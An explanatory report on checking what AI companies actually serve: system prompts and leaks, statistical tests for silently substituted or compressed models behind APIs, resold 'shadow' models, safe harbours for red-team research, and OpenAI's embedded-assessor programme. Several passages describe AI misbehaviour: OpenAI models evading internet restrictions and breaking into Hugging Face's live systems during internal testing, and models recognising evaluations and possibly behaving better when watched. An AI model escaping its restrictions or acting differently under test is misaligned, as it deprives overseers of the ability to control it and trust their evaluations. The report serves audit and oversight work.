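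Outsiders can't confirm that any published prompt is the one in use. They can ask the chatbot to recite its instructions, but the answer may be invented or incomplete. In July 2025 one user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Another user then got what looked like the text, and Willison considered whether the refusal had been a display error. He also realised that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. A model that can search the web may repeat a published prompt, so a match between the recited and published text is weak evidence that the prompt is in use.

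Accidental leaks are better evidence because the company didn't choose what to reveal. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several characters, including one meant to convince users that conspiracy theories were true. The lawmakers had asked xAI in their letter whether it planned a "conspiracy" version of Grok. The leak partly answered that question, though it shows the text only at one moment.

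Anthropic publishes its prompts more regularly. It has released those for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes. The published prompts omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use and don't cover the API. They also wouldn't have shown the word limits that harmed Claude Code in April 2026, because that product has a separate prompt. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include the system prompt in a report on each model. A regulator with access to the company's servers could compare that copy with the prompt in use.

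### How much a breakdown can prove

Breakdowns can provide strong causal evidence because part of the system changes while most of the rest stays the same. The best example is the word limit in Claude Code. Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each, so its evidence didn't rest on timing alone. Its evidence is weaker for the compiler error in Sonnet 4 because engineers couldn't reproduce the problem in that model. They undid the update as a precaution.

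The Grok case falls in between. Grok's posts on X are public and have timestamps, so anyone can check whether the antisemitic replies began and ended with the 16-hour window. But xAI suspended the bot, removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered.

People also have to notice a fault before anyone explains it. A workaround that users knew nothing about hid the problem behind Anthropic's compiler error for months. Stray Thai characters are hard to miss, but if a fault made Claude slightly too agreeable, many users might prefer it and few would complain. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often serving systems fail, and probably worse for subtle faults than for obvious ones.

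A company may not explain a failure even when everyone notices it. On 22 September 2026 (UTC), requests to several Claude models failed at a higher rate than usual for 80 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) includes the times and the fact that engineers had identified the cause, but not the cause itself. The Fable and Mythos models recovered before Opus 5. They may run on different servers from Opus 5, or the engineers may have repaired the models in that order.

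### A fault that users could measure themselves

Outsiders depend less on the company's explanation when the faulty software runs on their own computers. In July 2026 a security researcher tested Grok Build, a programming tool from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the tool sent the user's entire code repository to the company's cloud storage, even when asked only for a harmless reply. In one test the model needed 192 kilobytes of data, but the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 27,800 times as much. The upload included old versions of files, which can contain passwords the programmer later deleted.

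The researcher could establish this without a postmortem because the data left through a connection they controlled. They could also change one thing at a time. Switching off the setting that let the company use data to improve its models didn't stop the uploads. Two competing tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, didn't upload whole repositories. SpaceXAI maintained that it had respected users' choice to disable data upload, which is hard to reconcile with the test unless the company meant a different setting.

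The company then turned off the uploads on the server side, and repeated tests found no more of them. It also published the tool's code, about 844,530 lines. Willison found that remnants of the upload feature remained in the code but now returned an error. The company released the code all at once, without its change history, so readers couldn't see when or why engineers had added the feature.

Musk promised to delete everything the tool had uploaded. Users can check their own network traffic for new uploads, but they can't inspect the company's storage to see whether the old files are gone.

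## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Users could monitor Grok Build on their own computers, but a model behind an API runs on someone else's servers. The customer receives an answer and whatever other information the provider chooses to attach. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model's name is a claim by the provider, not a cryptographic proof. Providers have a financial reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run.

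Customers can still compare answers, and since 2024 several research teams have developed statistical tests for doing so. The tests are easiest to use on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama family, because anyone can download the parameters, run a correct copy and compare it with what a company sells under the same name.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the method that later researchers have used as a benchmark. A model picks its words partly by chance, so two correct copies will often answer the same prompt differently, and one odd answer proves nothing. The auditor instead collects many answers from the endpoint and from a reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own machine, using the same prompts and settings for both. The auditor then tests whether the two sets of answers come from the same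 probability distribution, which statisticians call the two-sample problem.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two distributions are. It needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are:

squared MMD = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two endpoint answers − 2 × average similarity of one answer from each

If the distributions are identical, an endpoint answer is, on average, as similar to a reference answer as to another endpoint answer, and the result is zero.

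The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. Suppose a prompt allows only the answers A and B. The reference gives A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, while the endpoint gives each half the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, as do one from the reference and one from the endpoint. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. With this kernel, it equals the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

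The auditor doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the discrepancy from samples. Say that ten answers from each source contain seven As from the reference and five from the endpoint. A permutation test shows whether that gap could be luck:

1. Calculate the discrepancy between the two samples.
2. Mix all 20 answers together, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate it again.
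3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
4. Count the share of shuffles with a discrepancy at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value.

With ten answers from each source, seven As against five gives a p-value of about 0.65, so the auditor has no evidence of a difference even though the endpoint isn't serving the model it names. The samples could easily look even more alike, because an endpoint that gives each answer half the time will produce seven or more As in about 17 per cent of samples of ten. With 100 answers from each source, 70 As against 50 would give a p-value below 0.01.

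Exact matching works badly for longer answers, because in a small sample no two may be identical. Gao and colleagues got better results with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character. They tried it on 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, with about ten answers to each. Across compressed and watermarked versions of five models, the median chance of detecting the change was 77.4 per cent. A 16-bit version was much harder to distinguish from the 32-bit original. The test always detected the replacement of one model with another, except for some pairs within the Llama family.

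### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies sold access to four Llama models. Eleven failed, giving answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers had set a faithful endpoint's chance of failing at roughly 1 per cent, so they would expect less than one failure if all 31 were faithful. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

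Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed all of theirs. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies knew of the research before its release. Because the code is public, anyone can run the test on current endpoints, but no one can rerun it on the endpoints as they were in 2024.

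At the time, only two of the companies disclosed practices that could alter a model's answers. One of them, Together AI, said it used compression, yet its endpoints passed the test. Either the tested endpoints weren't compressed or the test didn't detect the compression.

Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model, because a different sampling setting could also explain why its answers varied less than the reference's. A large discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean worse answers either. On a set of programming problems, the discrepancy between two endpoints accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores.

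### Server load changes the answers

A simpler test, checking whether the API and a trusted copy of the model give identical answers, is unreliable even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. The server then always takes the most likely token, so two correct copies should match, but they often don't. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared API services with their own copies of two small models on 100 prompts at this setting, and the outputs never matched exactly.

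Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to how busy the server is. Its researchers sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

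A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. A customer can therefore get a different answer to the same prompt because other people are using the service.

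The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This is strong evidence about the cause, because they changed one part of the system and the variation disappeared. The new calculations are slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

If providers served models this way, an auditor with the same weights, software and chips could treat a single unexpected token as evidence of a change. For now, auditors must allow for some noise, and *DiFR* (2025) describes one way to do this for open models. The auditor runs each of the provider's answers through a trusted copy, scores every token, and checks whether the discrepancies are larger than harmless rounding would produce.

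### Watching an endpoint for months

An audit like the one Gao and colleagues ran describes an endpoint only at the time of the test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running that test every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $146 a year for each endpoint, compared with 14 cents for the alternative they propose.

It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. Some APIs return these with the answer. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats the request to average out the noise. Comparing the averages with earlier ones gives

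S = average over tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|

In the example with A and B, the log probability of A falls from −0.36 to −0.69 and that of B rises from −1.20 to −0.69, so S is about 0.42. Each response contains both probabilities, whereas an auditor who saw only the chosen letters would need dozens of answers to estimate them. The auditor then uses a permutation test to check whether S is larger than chance would explain.

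Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The shift in the example would not have qualified, so the count probably leaves out many smaller changes.

All but three of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, and the 14 xAI endpoints showed one, in Grok 4. The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier detections. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 therefore remain unconfirmed, and nobody outside the companies knows what most of them were.

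Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens tie for most likely. At temperature zero, the server sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie so that only one appears.

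Fifteen requests can provide good evidence that something has changed. If two tokens are still tied and each appears half the time, three answers to the same prompt will be identical a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five of five separate prompts is about one in 1,000.

The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, recording that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence for the method than the earlier study had. It also shows that software can keep requesting a model by name after the provider has replaced it. The researchers found no usable prompt on 22 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

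Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would raise about 438 in a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by adding up evidence across tests, using a statistical method that remains valid however often the auditor checks the total.

### Compressed, mixed and resold models

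Output tests are weakest when the substitute closely resembles the original. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four open models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also too close to help much. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed only its family and developer. Questions about its size or compression got a correct answer less than 5 per cent of the time.

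Providers can also change only some of the answers. When a fifth of a large Llama model's answers came from a compressed version, the test by Gao and colleagues detected the change about as often as it raises false alarms. The misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 affected a smaller share of requests even at its peak, so a similarly small audit could well have missed it unless the wrong servers gave very different answers.

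Whole-model substitution is easier to find, even for some closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They used the developer's own API as the reference, so they didn't need the weights.

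Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the services using a fingerprinting program, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to a list of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one but gave answers unusually different from its own. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the program wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest endpoints and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Error rates that low can't account for eleven mismatches out of 24. The researchers caution that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that it doesn't show what the seller intended.

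Passing a test can also be misleading. One service's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint, and its answers to mathematics and science questions passed Gao and colleagues' test. Yet it scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, against 84 per cent for Google's own API. The other two services had almost the same low score, and the researchers couldn't establish why. An auditor who tested only mathematics and science would have wrongly cleared the endpoint for medical use.

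*KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of what it knows, and reports better results. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms when it compared each endpoint with itself. However, 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17 per cent.

### Developers who check their resellers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies sell access to them. Moonshot noticed large differences in how well these vendors' models made tool calls, which are precisely formatted requests a model sends to other software, such as a search engine. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor the same prompts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program then compares the vendor's responses with the official API's, including when the model calls a tool and what it sends.

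Such a test is less sensitive than comparing log probabilities, but its result is easier to interpret because a badly formatted tool call fails. The test can also help locate a fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The official API had made thousands of calls without a formatting error, so the errors on vLLM suggested a problem in the software rather than the model. A vendor could therefore fail the verifier because of its serving software, without having replaced or compressed the model.

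Moonshot released its Kimi K2.6 model with reference scores for its own API and a broader version of the verifier, as it explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The scores include 98.4 per cent on a mathematics competition and 91.0 on a test of reading text in images. Moonshot competes with the vendors it checks, so it benefits when they look worse. Vendors and customers can repeat the tests because the verifier is public, but they still have to accept Moonshot's API as the standard.

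*Token Arena* (2026) describes a similar comparison that doesn't depend on one developer. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to an endpoint and to the developer's own API, then scores the endpoint out of 100 for how closely the probabilities agree. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, and one below 95 as compressed or modified. It doesn't penalize providers for a compressed version that they label as such. This is sensible, since customers who know about the compression may accept slightly worse answers at a lower price.

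### When the developer's own API is the only source

None of these comparisons can establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic serves the model it names through its own API. Outsiders have no copy of the weights, so they can only compare new answers with earlier ones from the same company. They can detect a change made after monitoring begins, but not a compressed model that was already running on the first day, because its answers would stay consistent.

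Even so, detecting changes matters to anyone who relies on an earlier evaluation. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that providers reserve the right to replace a model, and that nothing in an old audit result shows that it has expired. Regulators have the same problem because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) warns, the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use. A regulator could use a cheap hourly test to decide when to repeat the full evaluation.

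The test wouldn't tell the regulator whether compression, a new system prompt, routing or hardware had caused the change. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. An auditor could narrow down the possibilities for an open model by compressing a copy or adding a prompt, then checking which version best matches the endpoint, but only the company can do this for a closed model.

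All of this assumes the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider that recognised a test could answer it with the correct model and give other customers a cheaper one. The best general protection is to make test requests resemble ordinary use. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), for example, identifies models from their one-word answers to an everyday question.

Providers can also make a test more expensive or stop returning the information it needs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made a one-token test more expensive there, though its own API still allowed one-token outputs. Providers may have reasons other than avoiding scrutiny. Several companies restricted access to detailed probabilities after researchers used them to work out parts of a closed model's internal structure. In March 2025, according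 to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial with a small Llama model, using one reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3 per cent under heavy use. For a closed model, a company could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would let customers check that the same weights were still in use without seeing them. But the provider has to agree to this, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The check also wouldn't detect a new system prompt unless the certificate covered that too.

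### Account terms and safe harbours

Outside auditors usually need an account, and the company they are testing can close it. The risk of losing the account depends on what they send. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", while Zhang and colleagues' tests included comparing how endpoints responded to harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. A company's misuse filters can flag such a test as a real attempt to cause harm.

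Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that terms written to stop misuse also discourage honest safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises their finding that none of the seven leading developers they examined offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers who broke the terms risked a ban or legal action. Some companies had researcher access programmes, but applicants could wait a long time for a reply. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

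AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains the two voluntary commitments that the proposal asks of companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take action against good-faith research in the public interest if the researcher followed established practices for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close the researcher's account for that work. Both commitments would apply even when the findings embarrassed the company. Researchers would have obligations too, such as protecting users' privacy.

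Some of this has since been put into practice. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard authorisation for good-faith AI testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Companies can use it instead of writing their own, but it protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it.

A safe harbour for substitution tests would also have to let auditors work unannounced. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers during their study because a warning could have changed what the endpoints served. Auditors could still report their results afterwards. The developers' terms prohibit reselling access, and OpenAI warns that using its API from an unsupported country can lead to suspension. An auditor who buys from a shadow API may therefore need protection from both the developer and the reseller, and a reseller whose owner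 is anonymous is unlikely to offer any.

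## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI offered some auditors a closer look than they can get by testing a closed model through its API. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. The others test AI systems for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Embedded assessors can in principle read records that no satellite image, lawsuit or API test would reveal, but OpenAI decides which records they see.

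### What testing from outside missed

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the case for letting auditors in before the programme existed. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024), they sorted audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and studies the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, the values it computes as it works, and the freedom to train it further. Grey-box access gives only part of this, such as token probabilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, including code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked mostly with black-box access.

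Casper and colleagues objected to relying on a model's inputs and outputs alone. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Google had a point, because source code reveals little about what a model has learned, but Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have the parameters and the company's records too.

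By 2026 the argument had shifted from assessing the model to assessing the company that uses it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most outside evaluators still tested checkpoints through an API. Meanwhile, developers were using their strongest models internally as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An evaluator who gets only the checkpoint doesn't see the software that monitors those agents, the permissions that restrict them or the staff who respond to alarms.

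That summer, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though it supports earlier access more directly than it supports placing assessors inside the company.

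Models may also recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) describes "evaluation awareness" as the ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt to it, for example by behaving more safely. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developer intends. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

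The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But in the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test, and only four tests in every 100 would show how it behaved otherwise. If it misbehaved in a tenth of the situations it took to be real, 100 informative tests would almost certainly expose this, but four would miss it about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Records of a model's ordinary work at the company are therefore valuable, because nobody staged that work as a test, but outsiders can't get them without the company's help.

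### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had already worked inside both companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer and report that it revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Customers never use that monitoring system, so testing Claude through the API would have been very unlikely to expose those vulnerabilities.

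In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident. They worked at OpenAI for six days but couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Still, the visit gave outsiders an account of the incident that did not come only from OpenAI.

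The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised more. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Employees have different levels of access, so Charnock and colleagues propose a standard for what counts as "employee-like." Under their standard, an assessor should have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If the assessor asks for anything else, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. They also want assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months.

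### The terms of the four assessments

Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's description of the four projects, and two of the assessors have published their own terms. The table summarises what OpenAI and the assessors announced in November.

| Assessor | Subject | Staff and time | Material | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; some researchers | Two reports |
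| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and resources | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts; monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of the training score | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts | One report, covering released models only |
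| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo Research's project amounts to 24 person-months of work, compared with METR's three weeks at Anthropic. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint studies with OpenAI, so its staff should need less time to learn how the company trains models. Many outside evaluators have had less than a week with a model before its release.

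OpenAI controls which assessors come in and what they see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the company must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more material during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

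Goodfire's role is less like an audit. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company can do useful safety work for OpenAI without giving the public an independent check on OpenAI.

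All the assessors must accept redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR negotiated a similar right before its October review of Anthropic. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over the company will read them without redactions.

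More seriously, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its users and the released models didn't, the committee would find out, but the public report could not mention it. The risks of internal use were one of the main reasons for embedding assessors.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in the principles it published in September, also asked for time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers could use the details. It is harder to justify for a finding about a model's honesty when people are already relying on that model.

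### Talking to staff

The rules for interviews are especially awkward. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitoring program was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it another way, perhaps from the program's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

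The requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But assessors interview people largely to learn what nobody has written down, which is the hardest information to confirm from documents. Star and Ruhleder learned why biologists weren't using the Worm Community System by visiting their laboratories and talking to more than 100 of them. Under Apollo's terms, much of what they heard would have needed confirmation from the laboratories' management.

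Assessors may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. This means an employee can't easily raise a problem discreetly through an assessor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

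OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. That overstates the problem, because the AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use them to document how Transluce itself worked.

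OpenAI does not seem to have kept Altman's pledge so far. Transluce, which has every reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI may still keep the pledge, since Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

METR's second project is also unsettled. On 14 October METR published a proposal for a control assessment, and OpenAI linked to it when announcing a further review of its monitoring systems. OpenAI describes that agreement as preliminary, so the proposal does not yet give METR access rights, even though METR and OpenAI have already completed one exercise of this kind.

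### "One part of one model's training"

The disagreement over access became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

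*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

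Chen's answer leaves open how much Apollo will eventually see. "Initial access" could mean that Apollo is starting with one part of one training run and will see more later, which would make the two accounts closer than they sound. But OpenAI said in November that Apollo's first stage would include selected public and unreleased models, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, the first stage is now smaller than OpenAI said it would be.

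The scope matters because of the claims Apollo is supposed to test:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Part of one model's training could provide evidence for the first claim as it applies to that model, or a counterexample. It could not show that no model had attempted subversion during months of work across the company, because the relevant records are elsewhere. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

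Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If it had not had this right, readers of its final reports might have assumed that a clean result covered everything OpenAI had announced. Chen's reaction suggests that exercising the right can strain the relationship that further access depends on.

### What each layer looks like from inside

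The agreements open some layers of OpenAI's systems much further than others, even if the company honours the November descriptions in full.

Pretraining data remains mostly hidden from the assessors. Apollo was to receive "relevant" training data to find out whether training had rewarded subversion. None of the four projects examines which books or websites OpenAI used, or whether they included test questions. The checkpoints promised to Apollo could also help it look for hidden traits of the kind that models pass on through lists of numbers, if the computing power OpenAI promised for independent testing covers training copies of its models.

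Training runs, especially reinforcement learning, are the most accessible layer. OpenAI chose the run METR will examine, its largest, but METR can choose what to look for and design its own experiments. It will work partly from samples, which can miss rare behaviour. If one transcript in 100,000 showed a serious attempt to evade control, a random sample of 10,000 would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. METR can improve its chances by searching for suspicious cases, and it will also have OpenAI's monitoring records. Pretraining is less accessible, and none of the four projects covers the loss figures that OpenAI published.

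The four projects don't cover how OpenAI divides its compute among research, training and customers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors could eventually check whether companies comply with an agreed slowdown, which would probably require records of this division. Anthropic has said it will let embedded assessors monitor its own figures.

The terms for internal use are promising as written. Apollo was to examine monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and METR may test the monitors again. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's descriptions deal mostly with monitoring and alignment. The Hugging Face incident, in which models got past restrictions on internet access, is a good reason to examine permissions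 just as closely.

None of the four projects focuses on how OpenAI serves its models to the public, including system prompts, routing and compression. Transluce will have privileged access to released models inside OpenAI, so it could compare their answers with those of the public API. This would help show whether customers receive the model they pay for, which outsiders can't check for a closed model. The comparison would require few resources, and Transluce could publish the result without OpenAI having to reveal much.

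### Security, privacy and trade secrets

OpenAI has reasons to limit access other than hiding bad results. An assessor working in the building will see and overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce may also work with OpenAI's competitors. Apollo's argument for reviews of training runs lists as an advantage that one evaluator can spread its expertise across several developers. A developer might reasonably worry that knowledge of its methods would reach competitors in the same way.

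Assessors who could read OpenAI's Slack would learn which problems worry the staff, but they would also see commercial plans, personnel matters and private remarks. ChatGPT conversation logs raise privacy concerns for people who never agreed to take part, as the dispute over the 20 million chats showed. Opposing lawyers in a lawsuit might also demand the assessors' notes, so Charnock and colleagues want the agreements to include procedures for court-ordered disclosures.

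Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train a model on the answers. An assessor who runs tests on OpenAI's own computers has to trust the company not to copy the questions.

Most of these risks can be remedied without refusing access. Casper and colleagues describe access that lets auditors run any test they like on a model but not copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, separating them from unrelated work, restricting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear power stations, banks, meat plants and drug factories. Embedding assessors may be safer than remote testing, because the most sensitive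 material never has to leave the building.

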